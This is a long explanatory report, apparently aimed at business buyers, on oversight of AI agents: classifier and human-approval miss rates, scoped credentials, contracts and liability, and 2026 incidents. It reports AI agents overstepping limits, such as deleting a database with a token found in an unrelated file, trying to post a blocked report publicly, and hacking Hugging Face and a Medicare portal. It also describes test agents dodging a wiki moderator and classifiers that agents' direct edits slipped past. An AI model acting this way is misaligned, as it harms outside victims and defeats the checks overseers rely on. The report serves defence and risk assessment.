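Most of the difference comes from what each test counted as dangerous. In one of the unclear tasks, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. A careful human reviewer with the same information would probably have missed many of them too.

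Real users also write vague requests, so that is not a reason to dismiss the high figures. The 52 staff cases may have been easier than average, since someone had already noticed that something was wrong. Ji and colleagues see their result as reflecting a different workload, not as contradicting Anthropic's figure.

A smaller part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside its project without review, and 36.8% of the state-changing actions in the test were such edits. When agents couldn't find the expected command for a cleanup, they edited the relevant files directly. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones.

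The newer figure of 54% could reflect a better classifier, but 24 actions are too few to be sure. The classifier also gave inconsistent results when Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions three times, missing 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Adding a sentence that stated the permitted scope helped far more than using a stronger model. For example, the sentence might limit deletions to files in the development area that belong to a named person and project. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code, and from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the three agents redid all 128 tasks with these sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

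Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A busy employee will sometimes leave out the rule that matters, and nobody has tested how well partial rules work. Even so, a company can put its standing limits into the agent's instructions once instead of relying on every user to remember them.

Some errors remained after the scope was clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a reviewer that can't read tool results can't determine whose job it is. In a test with several models, giving the reviewer those results cut the share of out-of-scope cancellations it missed from 60% to 4%. But Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer because they may contain planted instructions. In 16 of 30 cases, Codex's reviewer identified a medium-risk action as probably not authorised by the user but approved it anyway, usually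 because the effect seemed small or reversible.

A miss rate also leaves out how often the agent proposes a bad action. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with an out-of-scope change, compared with 24 for Qwen Code and 54 for Codex. These counts matter more to buyers because they reflect both how often the agent proposes a bad action and how often it is missed. However, they depend on the model as well as the product, and Codex was running GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's best model.

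### One thousand attempts to delete a database

Suppose agents send 1,000 commands that would delete a customer database, and reviewers perform as they did in Anthropic's tester study. Human approval alone would let 864 through, and the classifier alone would let 110 through. Requiring both would still let about 104 through, because reviewers would catch only about six of the commands that the classifier missed. A reviewer who sees only a few prompts a day might catch more.

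Suppose the company replaces the agent's key with a scoped credential that can read and update records but can't delete the database. The database rejects all 1,000 commands, regardless of which check failed. The agent might still find another way to delete the database, as the one at PocketOS did when it found a token in an unrelated file. The last column assumes that one in 100 of the commands that pass review succeeds by such a route.

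| Check | Deletions with a full-access key | Deletions with a scoped key |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 864 | About 9 |
| Classifier | 110 | About 1 |
| Both | 104 | About 1 |

In this example, human approval with a scoped key allows far fewer deletions than the classifier with a full-access key. But a scoped key that lets an agent read and update records still lets it leak them or fill them with errors, so a company needs to choose each credential's permissions based on the losses it most wants to prevent.

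### Separate environments and actions that can be undone

Work that needs broad permissions is safer in an environment that contains nothing valuable. A test system should have its own data and keys, because a separate copy offers little protection if the agent can also find the production key. Similarly, OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything stored there, including Codex's own credentials.

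Another approach lets the agent act but makes its changes easy to undo. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several designs for coding agents. In one, the system rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why it was blocked. Another, YoloFS, lets every command run and summarises the changes after each one. It gives the agent tools to inspect and reverse those changes, and holds the result for the user to judge.

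This works well for files, but a company can't roll back an email or recall a payment that a criminal has already withdrawn. It can get a similar benefit by having the agent save messages as drafts and by holding payments until the next day. Backups help with deletions if the agent's credentials can't delete the backups too.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how some of Anthropic's customers combine several of these measures. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Gusto, which makes business software, routes connections to other tools through a separate layer that limits the agent's permissions, and one engineer there checks every action by hand when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stopped auto mode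 from approving messages to other people. Anthropic selected these success stories, so they show that the measures are practical, but not how well they work.

### What companies say they allow

Many companies have loosened approval requirements for AI faster than they have improved their records of what it does. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

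The 70% could include companies that replaced manual approval with a classifier, or that now let an agent book meeting rooms, so it doesn't show that these agents run without any checks. It is more worrying that roughly three in ten respondents would let an agent investigate a security problem or change a production system with nobody checking its work.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only about a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that companies plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, but rarely do. Illumio benefits from such concerns, but the explanation is plausible, because companies have no urgent reason to reduce the access of an agent that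 already works.

### The cost of tight limits

Tight limits also stop useful work. At a wrongful block rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes a million ordinary actions a year would face 4,000 unnecessary blocks. Most would do little harm, because the agent usually finds another acceptable way to do the task. But on the deliberately unclear tasks that Yang and colleagues used, Claude Code blocked 37% of legitimate actions and Qwen Code blocked 31%.

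Frequent prompts also take up people's time. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions since the default changed. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but these customers may differ from others in many ways, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful code.

Limits that cause too much friction can make a company less safe. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox's protection. A blocked agent can also try a riskier alternative. At Anthropic, after Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and a classifier stopped it.

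Companies therefore shouldn't make every limit equally strict. Actions that would be expensive and hard to undo, such as deleting customer data or changing a supplier's bank details, justify a fixed limit in the credential. For routine work inside a separate environment, a classifier or a few narrow rules are usually enough. A company can also loosen a limit that keeps blocking legitimate work. If the accounts agent fails every week because it can't open purchase orders, the company can give it read access to them but not to the rest of the finance system.

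## Attacks on businesses by agents they did not deploy

Tight permissions protect a company only from its own agents. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, got into an Australian government statistics portal and took over a German programming wiki. None of the three victims had asked an agent to do anything. Criminals now also use agents deliberately, and they can target a company that has never bought an AI product.

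### The July intrusion from Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found the intruding agents itself. It uses language models to separate real warning signs from the daily noise in its security data, and a pattern across several of these signs exposed the attack. By then, the agents had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems.

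Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* replays 17,613 logged actions from July 9 to July 13, with a spike on Saturday, July 11. The total includes early actions in a third party's sandbox, before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read the log. Hugging Face had language models analyse it instead, and reconstructed the attack in hours.

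Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which meant sending them the attackers' real commands. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack, though it doesn't treat the episode as an argument against safety filters. A small firm without security staff could instead ask whether its security provider has a self-hosted model ready.

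Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing that the agents came from OpenAI's tests. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the case to law enforcement. In its July 16 disclosure, it guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (iTnews) cites people familiar with the investigation who said that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything.

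The known damage was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or the software it distributes. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. It also had to bring in outside investigators and ask its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend timing slowed its response.

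### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's agent got into the Australian portal while researching a question about medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government released to parliament, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes aggregate figures, and used a security flaw to reach files that weren't public.

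Early accounts differed on what the agent did in the Medicare portal. OpenAI's public statement, as reported in Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026), mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated as unproven. OpenAI's email to the agency, which became public later, mostly settles this. In it, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created one small test file. Neither side found evidence that the agent had reached personal records.

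The OpenAI agent was probably being tested. OpenAI called its use an internal evaluation, according to Novaknown, and Information Age adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes OpenAI's research team using it for internet research, which could mean ordinary staff use. No account suggests that a customer was using it.

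OpenAI notified the agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach by Australian dates. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of past runs, and then took another 29 days to send an email. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency began to assess it. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

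The victim needs to be able to receive a vendor's report of such a case, whatever duty the vendor has to make one. A company that publishes a security contact address should have someone read it several times a day, including weekends, and decide in advance who must hear about a credible warning.

### The takeover of DseWiki

Anyone could edit DseWiki, so the agents there didn't have to break in. The site was a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, used it as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Willison describes them as models in training on a web-research benchmark.

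Published edit counts range from 13,000 to 17,000, mostly because they cover different periods. Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week that began on June 16. For the whole episode, The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* repeats Reuters' figure of more than 15,000, and SiliconANGLE gives the researchers' total as roughly 17,000 posts. These two totals are compatible because "more than 15,000" is a minimum. With either total, at least three quarters of the activity fell in that one week.

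A volunteer moderator spotted the first spam on June 2 and deleted pages by hand every evening for six weeks, which Business Today (2026) puts at tens of hours of work. The agents responded to the moderator's alphabetical deletions by making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", so that they would be deleted last. The Next Web's statement that nobody noticed until late August can only refer to where the edits came from.

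Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company knew about the problem more than two months before outside researchers made it public. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

For a business, the closest equivalent is a customer forum, a review page or a support form. Agents can fill any of these without breaking through a security control, so a tool that looks only for break-ins would miss this activity. Limits on how fast new accounts can post would probably have helped the moderator more than any advanced defence.

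### Whose agents they were, and how often this happens

None of the three cases involved an agent working for a customer.

| Victim | The agents' task | Stage | How the victim found out | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A hacking test | Testing | Its own monitoring | Some internal data, code and credentials exposed |
| Medicare portal | Research on medical spending | Testing, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's email, 83 days later | Non-public program files read, one test file created |
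| DseWiki | A timed web-research test | Training, according to Willison | A moderator saw spam, and researchers later traced it | Tens of hours of cleaning up |

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports on more recently disclosed cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical and found those two only months later. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, mostly from May and June. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Transluce found a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. Transluce also found activity on other government sites that it couldn't clearly attribute to OpenAI.

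These numbers are small next to the amount of work the agents did. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. To illustrate, if one run in 100 million harmed an outsider, two billion runs would produce 20 incidents. A company whose own agents make 20,000 runs a year could ignore that rate. But outsiders are exposed to incidents from all of a developer's runs, and they have no say in how many runs there are.

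Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by late September was routine reading of public web pages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe case. OpenAI's plan after that attack includes network restrictions across its research systems and regular automated security tests. If these measures work, OpenAI should cause fewer accidents of this kind, but they will not prevent deliberate attacks on companies by other people.

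### Criminals who use agents

Three official sources reported more AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, but they differ in what they counted and how firmly they blamed AI.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

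Japan's figures are the most striking, but their link to AI is the weakest. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com (November 2026), in *Double Trouble*. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's figures cover unauthorised access with or without it. A single flaw in a widely used product could also lead many companies to report at once, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

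The FBI's December 5 warning was firmer about AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (Newsweek, December 2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. The warning is better evidence of attempted attacks than of successful ones, because attackers don't necessarily get into the systems they target.

In most such campaigns, outsiders can't easily tell how much a person directed and how much the agent did alone. The security firm Sysdig describes one case, JADEPUFFER, as the first ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026), a Chinese article about the Hugging Face attack, reports that the agent broke into servers, encrypted files and demanded a ransom without human instructions along the way. Sysdig sells security products, and its claim that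 this was the first such operation is hard to check, but the Hugging Face intrusion makes the rest believable.

### Simulated company networks

Tests by AISI indicate what the best models could do if an attacker had them without safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (AISI, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. AISI had hardened the network and hadn't planted any way in, and the models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

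Models had progressed very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network, but GPT-5.6 Sol never beat AISI's harder one.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended, though it isn't clear how much this helped. There were also no active defenders to watch for unusual activity or cut off a stolen account. The result therefore shows that a well-configured network may not stop these models if nobody responds to them, but not how likely they would be to succeed against a company with a working security team.

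The Hugging Face case partly fills that gap because the agents faced active defenders. They still gained administrative access, but Hugging Face's response removed it and limited the damage. One case isn't enough to tell how often an attack would end this way, and few companies watch their systems as closely as Hugging Face does.

### Do lab escapes preview what criminals will do?

Some experts see the summer's incidents as a preview of deliberate attacks. Geoff Webb, a data scientist at Monash University, told SBS News in *'Literally terrifying'* that the same systems would be alarming in the hands of a "malicious actor". OpenAI warns in its technical report that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

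There is a good argument for this view. There is reason to expect less trouble from a vendor agent in an office than from the same model in a lab, because the lab tests lack safeguards, run for a long time and involve hacking tasks. A criminal would choose those same conditions. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off an attacker's access, and the attacker doesn't need the agent to exceed its instructions, because its assigned task is to attack the company.

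The main thing criminals lack is the best models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that they would wait six to seven months for open-weight models to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) puts the gap on general benchmarks at only about three months, but Epoch AI's cyber figure is more relevant here.

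Assuming the gap stays constant, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview was in April would have appeared in October or November 2026. That roughly fits the timing of the autumn's attacks, although the NCSC saw the rise begin in September and some attackers were using commercial models. An open-weight match for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would arrive around May or June 2027. These estimates are rough because the gap could widen or narrow. Some attackers can also get these capabilities sooner by buying resold access to commercial models, at least until the vendor's filters or account checks stop them.

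Criminals may also lack the computing power to run as many agents as OpenAI did, but the $168 median suggests that an attack on a single network may need far fewer. At that price, an attacker could try 100 networks for less than $17,000, though this assumes access to GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

The opposing view is that companies already know how to stop nearly all of these attacks. The best support for this view is the NCSC's judgement, which is based on real attacks. The advice after the Hugging Face intrusion was also conventional. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* lists strong authentication, limits on outgoing connections, and treating code and other input from outsiders as untrusted. Several of these measures would have hindered the agents, which relied on exposed credentials and on files that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically.

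The NCSC said that good practice would prevent the attacks, but many companies don't follow it consistently. Cheap, persistent attacks make each lapse more likely to be exploited. If a company's defences stop 99% of attempts, an average of one gets through in a year with 100 attempts, and eight in a year with 800. The NCSC's judgement also covers attacks with the tools that criminals had in autumn 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol could not compromise AISI's hardened network, but models released only months later did, so the judgement may not hold for long.

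The two views therefore apply mostly to different periods. Ordinary security best explains which companies avoid harm today, and a company with limited money should spend it there first, on replacing exposed credentials and fixing systems that face the internet. By mid-2027, it should expect some attackers to get past defences that nobody is watching. Before then, it should run a practice attack on a weekend and measure how long someone with the authority to disconnect a system takes to do it.

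## What buyers can check and what contracts cover

A company can limit its own agent's access and defend its network against other people's agents. But it can't watch a vendor train or test the product, so it relies on the vendor's questionnaire answers, certificates, system cards and contract. For example, a wholesaler buying an agent to read suppliers' emails, look up invoices and eventually correct the ledger could see different risks at the planning, questionnaire, contract and renewal stages.

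### Choosing a task for the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from six security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give agents broad access. They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

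The agencies sort agent risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario. The last column of the table adds what a buyer can usually check before signing.

| Risk category | Scenario | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments | Whether the product works with a narrow credential of its own |
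| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old permission checks after an attacker takes over an add-on | Whether the product checks permission for every request |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because a user asked | Published tests, and a trial on the company's own tasks |
| Structural | Linked agents accept one another's errors until the whole system fails | Which other agents, tools and software components the product uses |
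| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment and nobody can tell which one made the mistake | Whether the logs record every action and the customer can export them |

An agent's behaviour is the hardest of these to check in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners warn that evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use. In August, ASD cited the gym-booking agent as a real example of this category.

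The procurement scenario is close to what the wholesaler has in mind. In it, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. By the agencies' standard, an agent that can change the ledger is probably too risky for a first project. Many companies are less cautious, judging by how many have loosened their approval rules for AI. The wholesaler could start with an agent that only reads invoices and drafts replies, and consider ledger corrections once it has a few months of logs.

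The agencies' advice isn't binding, but the EU AI Act imposes similar duties on companies that use high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These companies must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it in the workplace. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these, so companies should check which date is in force. An invoice agent probably isn't on the high-risk list, but the same product could be covered if the personnel department started using it to rank applicants.

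### Certificates and published safety information

When the wholesaler sends its security questionnaire, vendors will probably answer much of it with certificates. Anthropic, for example, offers buyers audit reports such as SOC 2 Type II, in which an independent auditor checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Other common certificates are ISO 27001, for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI.

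These certificates help the wholesaler judge whether a vendor will keep its invoices confidential. They don't show how often the agent changes the wrong invoice or what it does when the ledger rejects a command.

Public information about agents' behaviour is scarce. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 widely used agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for agents that automate business workflows and 44% for chat products with agent features. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

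Only four agents had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying models. One of the Index's case studies counts only two agents with their own system cards.

The counts cover what vendors publish, and a vendor may show a customer more under a confidentiality agreement. They describe the market at the end of 2025 and exclude products that only write code. Staufer and colleagues asked every company for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments. A gap in the Index is therefore worth asking the vendor about, but it doesn't prove that the vendor did no testing.

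HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is a typical case. HubSpot lists certificates such as SOC 2 and had an outside firm try to break into the product, but it published neither the method nor the results of that test. By default, Breeze asks for approval before acting, though customers can let agents run in the background without approval. The researchers found no documented way to stop a running agent in four products, including Breeze. A buyer can check this in a trial by starting a harmless task and trying to stop it.

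### From a tested model to a working product

A vendor without test results for its own agent may send the model developer's system card instead. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a card usually exists. It is useful for comparing models, for example on resistance to prompt injection, but the model is only one part of the agent the wholesaler is buying.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness can include approval checkpoints. A vendor that removes a checkpoint or adds a tool has changed the product, even though the model and its system card stay the same.

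Long tasks widen the gap because each step is another chance for an error. If a model gets 99% of single steps right, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). In the other 18% of cases, whether an error spoils a draft or sends a wrong payment depends on the credentials the wholesaler gives the agent.

Better audits would close part of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to check developers' safety claims using non-public information. It reports that most outside assessments today use only public information and publicly available products. It proposes four levels of assurance; the best current practice reaches the first, and the top two aren't feasible yet. It also warns against judging a whole system by testing one part, and notes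 that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often.

Several of the authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would benefit from more auditing. But their warning that audit findings go out of date applies to any product that the vendor keeps updating. Even the most thorough audit of a developer would not cover the permissions in the wholesaler's accounting system.

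The wholesaler can learn more by running its own trial with a copy of the ledger and the credentials it plans to issue. The trial should include an invoice the agent can't open and a supplier email with planted instructions, since easy tasks reveal little about overreach or injection. Even after 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%.

### How developers rank risks, and what buyers ask

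The risks a vendor's developers worry about partly determine what it tests. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different team building an agent product. The table shows how many developers raised each risk.

| Risk | Developers who raised it |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
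| Leaks of personal or company information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected systems | 10 |
| Agents breaking their rules | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for an agent's actions | 8 |
| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

These counts show which risks came up in conversation, not how serious the developers thought they were. In a separate exercise, each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product. Their reasons for ranking a risk highly included harm to the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), loss of users (13), failures after release (12) and breaches of regulations (11). Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product and business risks ahead of wider harms such as job losses and, more surprisingly, end users' privacy.

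Fewer than a quarter of the developers raised the risk of agents breaking their rules, although one had an IT agent that the security team caught "trying to find and delete root folder". A company whose records were in that folder would probably be more concerned about this risk. Developers also had practical reasons to put off safeguards. Twenty-two said safeguards added engineering costs, and 15 described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job.

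All the developers worked at one company and had some experience dealing with agent risks, so they may be more attentive than most. The results could be quite different at a start-up with no ethics board.

Buyers have some influence over these priorities. One developer gave leaks to outside tools a high priority because clients always worry about sharing personal details such as ID numbers. Another said that clients in regulated or high-stakes settings want a record of every step. There is less sign that buyers ask what an agent may do without approval. In the survey that Zorz reported, relatively few decision-makers named defining an agent's permissions as a main control. This evidence is indirect, because neither study collected buyers' questionnaires, but it suggests that buyers think more about who can see their data than about what an agent can do to it. The wholesaler could correct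 for this with a few extra questions:

- Which actions can the agent take without approval under the default settings?
- What does it do when a system denies it access?
- Can we limit its credentials to named operations?
- How often did this product, in its own harness, overreach or follow planted instructions in your tests?
- How soon would you tell us if it misbehaved at another customer?

A vendor that can't answer the fourth question may still have a good product, but the wholesaler then has to do that testing itself.

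### Liability caps and indemnities

The contract determines who pays if the agent damages the ledger. The standard business terms of three vendors are similar: the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and the new terms described in Linear's *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026). Linear makes project-management software with AI features.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Linear |
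|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months | The same caps for both sides |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud, indemnities, customer's breach of the use restrictions |
| Outside claims the vendor will defend | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

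OpenAI's cap still applied in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a model-written summary on a site that tracks companies' terms.

Suppose the wholesaler pays $24,000 a year, and the agent corrupts the ledger, causing $400,000 in repair costs and lost sales. The wholesaler could recover at most $24,000 from OpenAI, or 6% of the loss, unless it could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It might recover almost nothing, because both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes lost data and the cost of buying a substitute. OpenAI's exclusion of indirect losses doesn't apply if OpenAI breaches its security commitments, but the 12-month cap still does.

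The indemnities (promises to defend the other side and pay its costs when an outsider sues) are also narrow. They would help if someone claimed that the agent's output copied a protected work, but not if a supplier sued because the agent had sent the supplier's bank details to a stranger. Anthropic's promise excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other companies' technology, and most business agents combine them. OpenAI withdraws its protection for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. OpenAI's customers also have to cover OpenAI against outside claims related to applications they build on its models.

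Beta services come with even less protection. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms accept "no liability" for them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Agent features often start as betas or previews, so the wholesaler should check the status of each one before using it on live records.

Big buyers can get different terms. The reseller Carahsoft publishes a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal agencies. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to include contract terms that bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In a December 2025 memo, it required terms on accuracy and political neutrality in contracts for language models. Neither memo is specific to agents. A wholesaler has less bargaining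 power, but it could ask for a higher cap on the vendor's liability for damage to its records.

### Responsibility for the agent's actions

Under the agent clause in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for what it does. The customer must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including reviewing the agent's actions. If an agent makes a wrong purchase, the customer must take it up with the bank or payment provider. These terms override OpenAI's main agreement where the two conflict. ConductAtlas dates the new responsibilities to 30 September.

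Other vendors' terms use older wording but have much the same effect. Anthropic's customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding when a person should review the output. According to a forum copy of *Updates to legal terms* from Vercel, a web-hosting company, its customers are responsible for the actions of their authorised users.

Vendors have good reasons for this division. OpenAI can't know which of the wholesaler's staff may change bank details, or whether an unusual payment is a mistake. Staufer and colleagues similarly point out that agent-building platforms can't anticipate every use. Strict limits can also make a product worse. One IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is", and 12 of the 35 described a trade-off between safeguards and performance.

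Customers can choose only from the settings a product offers. PocketOS, for example, apparently had no simple way to create a token that could only change domains. Staufer and colleagues note that customers also can't inspect how the model behaves, whereas a vendor can learn from failures at thousands of companies. Even the developers disagree about who is responsible. One said that if the tool works badly, "the office worker is to blame", while another said "you don't want to fire an employee" for an agent's mistake.

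A fairer contract would make the vendor responsible for setting safe defaults, supporting narrow permissions and reporting known failures, and the customer responsible for any broader access it grants. The May guidance recommends a similar division of work, in which developers build in human control points, and vendors and operators set products to stop and escalate when uncertain. Current terms leave the customer with most of the financial risk even when the vendor chose the setting that failed.

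### Notice when something goes wrong

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main terms require customers to report a compromised account promptly. A vendor's duty to report is usually in a separate data processing addendum and concerns personal data. EU data protection law requires a vendor that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data without undue delay. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* also makes OpenAI liable for its subcontractors, up to the liability cap in the main agreement.

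An agent that overwrites ledger entries may not breach anyone's personal data, so a duty to report such breaches might not apply. Given how late OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, the wholesaler should ask for a separate promise. It could require the vendor to report within 72 hours of learning that the product had exceeded its instructions in a way that could affect the wholesaler. Vendors may resist because minor overreach is common, so the parties could limit the promise to actions that change, delete or expose a customer's data.

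### Insurance and certificates for agents

If the vendor won't pay for a loss, the wholesaler may look to its insurer, but insurers are trying to limit this exposure. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. Whether a business has lost cover depends on whether its insurer adopted them.

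Cyber insurance may not cover damage caused by an agent, because some policies pay mainly for attacks, and no attacker was involved when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. Before signing the vendor's contract, the wholesaler should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers damage by an AI agent acting with valid credentials.

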